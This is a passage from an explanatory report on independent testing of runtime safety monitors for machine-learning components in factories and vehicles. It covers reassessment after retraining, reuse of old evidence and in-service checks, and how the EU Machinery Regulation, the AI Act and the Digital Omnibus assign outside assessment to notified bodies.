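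In normal traffic, training removed 0.21 crashes per kilometre, and the number that the monitor prevented fell by about the same amount, from 0.38 to 0.17. On balance, the network had learned to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. An assessor who applied the monitor's old success rate to the new network would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

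The monitor made every version safer, and the fifth version with the monitor was still much safer than the first. The car was also extremely immature, crashing every few kilometres, and the results come from a single course of training. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect can occur. The paper gives no confidence limits, and the small difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could easily be chance. The fall in the monitor's success rate is much harder to attribute to chance, because it was between 14 and 19 percentage points at every traffic level.

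Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the component and monitor together every time the component changes. This is expensive for a company that retrains often, but their results give good reason not to assume the old miss rate still holds. The miss rate at Renault could also change if the weld model learned to handle dark pictures. The monitor would still raise alarms on those pictures, mostly unnecessarily, and the model's remaining errors might be on clear pictures that the monitor accepts.

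### What calls for a new assessment

Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures of a monitor are valid only for one component and one operational design domain. A report should therefore list the changes that end its validity, whatever further duties the law imposes after a modification. For the warehouse monitor, the list might be:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to test |
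|---|---|---|
| Retrained component | It makes different errors | The monitor on the new component's errors, then the whole system |
| New alarm threshold | Misses and false alarms both change | Recorded scores at the new threshold, then unseen pictures |
| New camera | Pictures and delays differ for both component and monitor | New pictures and the time to each alarm |
| New site | Hazards occur in different proportions | A random sample from the site and its particular hazards |
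| Drift, such as ageing lamps or new work clothes | Conditions slowly leave those of the test | Regular samples from operation |

A changed threshold takes the least work to assess if the laboratory kept the monitor's score for each picture. A retrained component is harder, because nobody can tell from the change which behaviour it affects. Conventional tools trace which parts of a program an edit can influence and rerun only the relevant tests. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for a retrained model, because its behaviour can change without any edit to the source code.

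*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, argues that testers can often keep their task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts, but need new evidence about a model's outputs after a material change. It recommends more retesting when the stakes are high or the change is opaque. Testers can also run a new version in "shadow", alongside normal work but without controlling anything. In the warehouse, the old component would steer the vehicle while the laboratory collected the new one's errors and checked whether the monitor caught them.

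### Reusing evidence from before the change

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a method for giving partial credit to evidence collected before a change. Assessors often keep all or none of this evidence. The paper's example is an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The claim being assessed is that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

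1. The assessor starts with 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season.
2. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. On this basis, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.
3. Many different probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.
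4. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%.

In this example, 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. The benefit levels off, so more winter driving would add little. Most of the final confidence comes from the 80% the assessor assumed at the start. Without such an assumption, the 3/n rule would require about 3,000 failure-free summer scenarios for 95% confidence. An independent assessor should therefore not simply accept the developer's figures for the first two steps.

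The method could help when a monitor moves to a second, less crowded warehouse. It doesn't cover a retrained component, since Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

Old evidence can also depend on an assumption that later turns out to be false. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) proposes recording which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on, so that an assessor can withdraw only the affected results. For example, a laboratory might use software to make old pictures resemble those from a new camera. If the conversion proves inaccurate, the assessor can withdraw the results for converted pictures and keep those for pictures taken with the new camera.

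*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader process. A change triggers an impact assessment, after which developers repeat only part of the original safety work, retrain the component and create new monitors. New monitors are necessary because retraining changes the component's accuracy, which the old monitors' training labels were based on. In an example with road signs, the developers degrade pictures by varying amounts and measure the component's accuracy at each level. The monitor learns to signal normal driving above 70% accuracy, reduced speed between 40% and 70%, and a stop below 40%.

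### Checking a monitor in service

A plant can detect some changes without knowing whether any output was right. It can record brightness, alarm scores and the number of alarms per shift, and investigate when these change. But a steady alarm rate doesn't prove the monitor still works, because a new kind of error that triggers no alarm leaves the rate unchanged.

To estimate precision, the plant only needs to check the pictures that set off an alarm, which an operator on the weld line examines anyway. Misses are harder to find because nobody normally examines welds that pass without an alarm, so the plant has to inspect a random sample of them. If it re-examines 100 a day and finds no defect in 30 days, fewer than about 0.1% of such welds are likely to be defective. This directly measures how often the component and monitor fail together on real errors. But if only 1.4% of all welds are defective,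 the system could still be missing about one in 14 of them.

In the warehouse, later pictures can reveal earlier errors. If a detection box suddenly appears around a worker in the middle of an aisle, the component probably missed that worker a moment before, and the plant can check whether the monitor raised an alarm. Disagreements between the camera and a laser can also reveal errors. Neither method finds a worker whom every sensor missed throughout.

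*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines a procedure for when conditions drift from those under which someone chose a threshold. The procedure gradually gives old results less weight and, when performance deteriorates, chooses between retraining the model and qualifying the threshold again. Giving old results less weight limits what the record can show. If every new case cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the record never counts for more than 100 cases, and by the 3/n rule it can't show a miss rate below about 3%. A slower reduction allows a stronger claim but takes longer to reveal a change. A plant that needs both a strong claim and an early warning can use the full record for the claim and a short recent one for the warning. After a warning, it can run the vehicles more slowly until the laboratory has tested the monitor again.

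## Who requires an outside assessment, and who may carry it out?

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require an outside body to assess some of the machine-learning systems that protect people from machines. It is not clear whether this includes systems that stop learning before they go on sale. The weld monitor at Renault would probably not need such an assessment, so a test like LNE's would still be voluntary.

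### Which products the EU rule covers

The rule is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. A correction in July 2023 changed the starting date, so older guides may give an earlier one.

Annex I of the regulation lists products that present a serious risk. Part A includes safety components that protect people through "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if only part of their behaviour evolves. It also includes machines with such a system built in, but only the built-in system needs the outside assessment.

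A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A safety component is a part, possibly just software, that a supplier sells separately to fulfil a safety function. The machine must be able to work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. The warehouse monitor is probably a safety component if a supplier sells it to vehicle makers, but it is a built-in system if a vehicle maker develops it for its own vehicles. A factory that builds a machine only for itself must still follow the rules, because the regulation treats it as the manufacturer.

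The weld monitor is different because it helps judge finished parts and does not protect anyone from the machine that makes them. A bad weld could endanger a driver years later, but that risk comes from the car rather than the machine.

### How the assessment works

The procedure depends on where the product appears in Annex I:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| In Part A | Always a notified body |
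| In Part B | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
| Not in Annex I | The manufacturer |

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Products in Part A need an outside assessment even if they follow such a standard. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, describes third-party assessment as compulsory for all six categories in Part A.

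The manufacturer of a Part A product can choose between three procedures:

- **Type examination:** the notified body examines the design and a sample of the product. The manufacturer then makes sure that every unit matches the approved type.
- **Full quality assurance:** the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its products.
- **Unit verification:** the notified body examines each individual product, which suits a machine that the manufacturer builds only once.

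A supplier that sells the same monitor to 20 plants would probably choose type examination. One that releases a new version every few weeks might prefer quality assurance, where the notified body mainly assesses how the company develops and tests its versions. The two certificates give a buyer different evidence, because the notified body examines a particular version of the monitor in type examination but relies more on the company's own tests when it approves a quality system.

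In each procedure, the notified body judges whether the product meets the regulation's essential health and safety requirements. These requirements are general and set no minimum recall. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that cannot fully meet an objective with current technology must come as close to it as possible. If the warehouse monitor catches 93% of errors, the notified body therefore has to decide for itself, from the risk assessment, whether that is enough. If the product does not meet the requirements, the body must demand corrections and withhold the certificate.

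Buyers can check whether this assessment took place. If it did, the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU requirements, must include the notified body's number. The Commission publishes a list of these bodies and the work each may do.

Machine learning is in Part A partly because it is new. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs there if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for the technology. The Commission can move a category to Part B as knowledge improves, so the compulsory outside assessment may not be permanent.

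### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

The regulation defines 38 terms, but "self-evolving" is not one of them. Suppose a supplier trains the warehouse monitor and freezes its internal values before selling it. The monitor learned its behaviour from data, but it learns nothing more in the warehouse.

On a narrow reading, this monitor is not self-evolving because its behaviour no longer changes. Part of the regulation's wording supports this reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, a requirement that makes little sense for a frozen model.

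The term "self-evolving behaviour" can be read broadly, so that a component's training counts as its evolution. Browne (2025) discusses the term for the testing company Intertek in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*. Intertek (2025) describes an interpretation that would cover most components based on machine learning, including pre-trained neural networks and models frozen after training, because people find a trained model hard to predict whether or not it continues to learn. The argument deserves consideration even though Intertek would gain business from compulsory assessments. The person detector that missed a quarter of the people in Fraunhofer's test, for example, would be dangerous even if it never changed in use.

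The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) also takes the broad view that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body. However, it explains the design rules as limits on a system that "adapts and learns" during operation, which fits the narrow reading better.

The wording therefore supports the narrow reading, but the purpose of Part A supports the broad one, because frozen models raise the same doubts about risk assessment that can put a technology in Part A. A cautious supplier should assume that the broad reading applies, since relying on the narrow one could mean having to withdraw the product later.

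The Commission's planned guide to the regulation may help, but its section on AI was not ready in November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article from a company that sells compliance software, the Commission had by then published four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, but the guide's editorial group had not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions. The guide will not be legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the regulation.

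Notified bodies set up a working group on AI safety functions, which was due to discuss them in June 2025, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation has focused on a different term, "safety component". Its example, in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake. If that AI had stopped learning before it was sold, the narrow reading would keep it out of Part A.

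### Why the answer matters more for monitors than for detectors

Even on the narrow reading, a frozen person detector would probably need an outside assessment for now. Part B includes protective devices that detect people, and manufacturers may assess these without an outside body only if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement. At the meeting in April 2025, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. The European Commission said at the same meeting that manufacturers would still need a third-party assessment if a standard was late.

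A monitor is harder to classify. The warehouse monitor raises an alarm when the detector may be wrong, but does not detect people itself. If it counts as a "logic unit to ensure safety functions", it is in Part B and the same rules apply. But the regulation's list of safety components also includes a broader description, "software ensuring safety functions", which is not in Annex I. If a frozen monitor fits only that description, the supplier could assess it without an outside body. Whether anyone other than the supplier has to examine the monitor could then depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".

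### A fixed rule that guards a learned component

A monitor that applies fixed rules does not use machine learning, so it can't fall under the Part A clause by itself. But adding such a monitor does not exempt the component it watches. What matters is whether people's safety depends on the learned component, as three versions of the warehouse vehicle show:

| Design | Does the neural network ensure a safety function? | Does the Part A clause apply? |
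|---|---|---|
| The network plans the route, and a laser stops the vehicle for any obstacle | No | No |
| The network decides whether an obstacle is a person, and the vehicle stops only for people | Yes | Yes, if the network is "self-evolving" |
| The same network, with a fixed brightness rule that stops the vehicle in poor light | Yes | Yes, if the network is "self-evolving" |

In the first design, the laser protects people whatever the network does. The laser device itself would be in Part B. In the third design, the brightness rule is simple, but the vehicle still relies on the network to recognise people in good light. An assessor would probably have to examine the rule as well, because it limits when the vehicle relies on the network.

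The Fraunhofer robot arm resembles the second design. The clause gives manufacturers a reason to choose the first design. This incentive is useful because a fixed stopping rule is also easier to verify, although stopping for every obstacle slows the vehicle.

### What happens after a modification

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. They have to declare that it meets the requirements and repeat the assessment, with a notified body if the product is in Part A. The Machinery Regulation covers changes to software as well as hardware, but all of these conditions must be met:

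1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose a plant's engineers retrain the vehicle's person detector with pictures from a new hall. The manufacturer did not plan this, and the new version misses more crouching workers. To compensate, the plant has to connect an additional laser scanner to the vehicle's safety controls. This meets all three conditions, so the plant becomes responsible as if it had made the vehicle.

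If the manufacturer had planned the retraining, the first condition would not be met. But after a type examination, the manufacturer still has to inform the notified body of changes to the approved product that may affect compliance, and these changes need additional approval.

The legal test covers far fewer cases than the technical reasons for testing a monitor again. A plant might also miss that the second condition applies if it tests only the retrained network. Terrosi and colleagues advise testing the network together with its monitor.

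### How the Digital Omnibus changed the rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in certain products. The requirements cover areas such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They apply directly for products in Section A of the act's first annex. Most of the act does not apply for products in Section B, and the requirements have to be set through the law for that sector.

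In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission now has to add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the member states. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

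The dates leave up to 18 months in which notified bodies will assess learned safety components without these AI-specific requirements. The general machinery requirements will still apply, including the duty to assess and reduce risks. Until suitable machinery standards exist, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new AI requirements.

Supporters of the change want to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis from a French occupational safety organisation, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Ireland raised a similar concern at the expert group's meeting in April 2025, when it asked whether machinery and AI would need two different notified bodies. The European Commission could not yet give a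 definite answer.

The trade unions reply that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The Omnibus's own introduction supports this by listing provisions that let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. The AI Act also made its requirements part of each sector's normal assessment procedure. Moving machinery out of Section A therefore probably saves less work than the comparison between one assessment and two suggests.

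The unions mainly object that nobody knows exactly how the Commission will carry over the AI Act's protections. They argue that standards can't fill the gap in the meantime, because standards can only describe how to meet legal requirements, not create them. The objection is fair, but the unions' description of a two-year limbo overstates what workers have lost, because the AI Act's requirements for such products had not yet begun to apply. They were due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 even for products that remain in Section A. For machinery, the loss so far is a year's delay and less certainty about the final rules.

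### The dispute over "safety component"

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The introduction excludes AI intended only for purposes such as user assistance, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists a further provision that narrows the term from August 2028.

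Social Europe has published the unions' warning that narrowing the wording further could exclude AI-supported braking on forklifts. The present wording should cover a system whose stated purpose is to avoid hitting people. It also still covers components whose failure endangers people, which should include some products with misleading descriptions. But the provider states the intended purpose, and might describe the same braking system as driver assistance. An assessor would have to compare that description with what the forklift does when the system fails.

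The Machinery Regulation keeps its own definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a notified body must be involved. The AI Act's definition matters for the future AI requirements, which will apply to AI systems that the act classifies as high-risk. That classification also depends on whether the product requires a third-party assessment, so the unclear meaning of "self-evolving" could affect both who assesses a frozen monitor and which requirements it must meet.

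### What an assessor can demand to see

Where the AI Act applies directly, it gives notified bodies strong powers. This will be the case for AI in products such as pressure equipment and lifts if the product requires a third-party assessment. Annex VII of the act allows the notified body to:

- have full access to the training, validation and test data, where this is relevant and necessary for its work;
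- require more evidence or further tests from the provider;
- carry out its own tests if the provider's are not satisfactory;
- examine the model itself, including its parameters, if all other reasonable means of checking it have proved insufficient.

The notified body gets access to the model only as a last resort. It has to give reasons for its request, and the law still protects the provider's trade secrets.

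Machinery assessors might not receive the same powers. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the delegated acts must reflect, including the requirements for data, quality management and incident reporting. The list omits Annex VII and the article on conformity assessment that refers to it. The delegated acts will also change the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements, not its assessment procedures.

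A notified body for machinery can refuse a certificate if the manufacturer's evidence is inadequate. But it has no explicit right to the training data, so a manufacturer could argue that a summary of them is enough. The Machinery Regulation gives national authorities access to source code in the technical documentation when they need it to check compliance, but source code reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on values learned from data.

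### Outside assessors in rail, aviation and Japanese plants

Other sectors give the outside assessor a different position:

| Sector | Who examines safety | What the outsider decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU railways | An independent assessment body, for significant changes | Whether the company has managed the risks properly |
| EU aviation | The manufacturer's approved design organisation, under the supervision of the aviation authority EASA | EASA decides whether to certify the aircraft |
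| Japanese industrial plants | Plant operators and their suppliers, under voluntary government guidance | An outside decision is not compulsory |

A railway company proposing a change first decides whether the change is significant enough to need assessment by the independent body. The company remains responsible for safety after receiving the body's report. The same arrangement would suit a factory that often changes its machines, but it depends on an honest first decision, and the factory might wrongly classify retraining a detector as a minor change.

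In aviation, the manufacturer must arrange an independent check within its own design organisation, and EASA chooses which parts to examine more closely. A public authority makes the final decision, whereas a notified body for machinery is often a private company. The authority's staff don't depend on winning the manufacturer's next contract. But such a system needs a large public body with enough specialists, which would be harder to staff for machinery because there are far more types of factory machine than types of aircraft.

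Japan's guidance on AI in plant safety, first published in 2020, helps operators and suppliers agree on reliability requirements and record how they checked them. This approach draws on the operator's knowledge of the plant, which an outside assessor may lack, but it gives less protection when both companies want the system running quickly.

### Who can do the work now

A laboratory can test a monitor without permission from any government, but only a notified body can issue the certificates that the Machinery Regulation requires. The organisations a European manufacturer might turn to have different roles:

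| Organisation | What it can offer | Can it issue the required certificate? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNE | Tests of AI systems, and certification of the processes used to develop them | Only if designated for this kind of product | The client, or a research programme |
| TÜV companies | Testing, inspection and certification | Only those designated for this kind of product | The manufacturer |
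| EU testing and experimentation facilities | Trials in realistic conditions, for example at the AI-MATTERS sites for manufacturing | Not as a facility | The client, with public funding covering part of the cost |

LNE certifies companies' development processes. A certificate is useful evidence of good practice, but it doesn't show how many errors a particular monitor misses. Several TÜV companies were notified bodies under the old machinery directive. They need a new designation under the new regulation, and a buyer should check that it covers machine-learning safety components, not only saws or presses.

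The testing and experimentation facilities are most useful before certification. A small company could test its monitor there in a realistic production hall and fix any faults before paying a notified body. Some facilities also advise developers, so they are less suited to judging the result independently.

The Machinery Regulation requires notified bodies to be independent third parties. They may not design, supply, buy or use the products they assess, or do consultancy that conflicts with their independence. They also may not pay the staff responsible for assessments by the number they carry out or by the results. These rules would almost certainly prevent NVIDIA's inspection laboratory from acting as the notified body for a robot that contains NVIDIA's components.

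However, the manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fee. The same arrangement produced false pollution reports in Gujarat, although notified bodies are supervised and can lose their designation. The regulation requires them to consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies when they set fees, but it does not specify the fees.

With the client's agreement, a notified body can subcontract tests to a laboratory that meets the same requirements for independence and competence, but it remains fully responsible for the work. For example, a notified body that has experience with machines but not with neural networks could hire a laboratory such as LNE to measure a monitor's misses.

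### Are there enough qualified assessors?

Before a notified body is designated, a national authority checks its competence. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, or two months if it is not. These periods don't include the initial check or the time needed to hire specialists, which could take much longer.

The available evidence suggests that capacity is a problem for AI assessments in general. The Omnibus gives delays in setting up national assessment systems as one reason for postponing the AI Act's requirements. It also allows existing notified bodies in Section A sectors to assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026, during which they can apply for full designation. Machinery is no longer in Section A, so this arrangement does not cover it.

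Practical experience may be even scarcer. In April 2025, the standards bodies' representative told the European Commission's expert group that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems, so notified bodies have probably had few chances to assess one. LNE's test at Renault is one of the few published cases of an outsider testing an industrial monitor, but it concerned images of welds, not the protection of workers. The accreditation of NVIDIA's laboratory covers AI in safety functions, but the method it lists is document review.

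A buyer will also find it hard to tell which notified bodies understand a particular kind of AI. Designations under the AI Act will use separate codes for systems that process images, sound, text or structured data, but designations under the Machinery Regulation specify assessment procedures and categories of machinery instead. A body designated for learned safety components might have assessed only systems that analyse vibration, so a company with a camera monitor should ask which image-based systems its assessors have tested.
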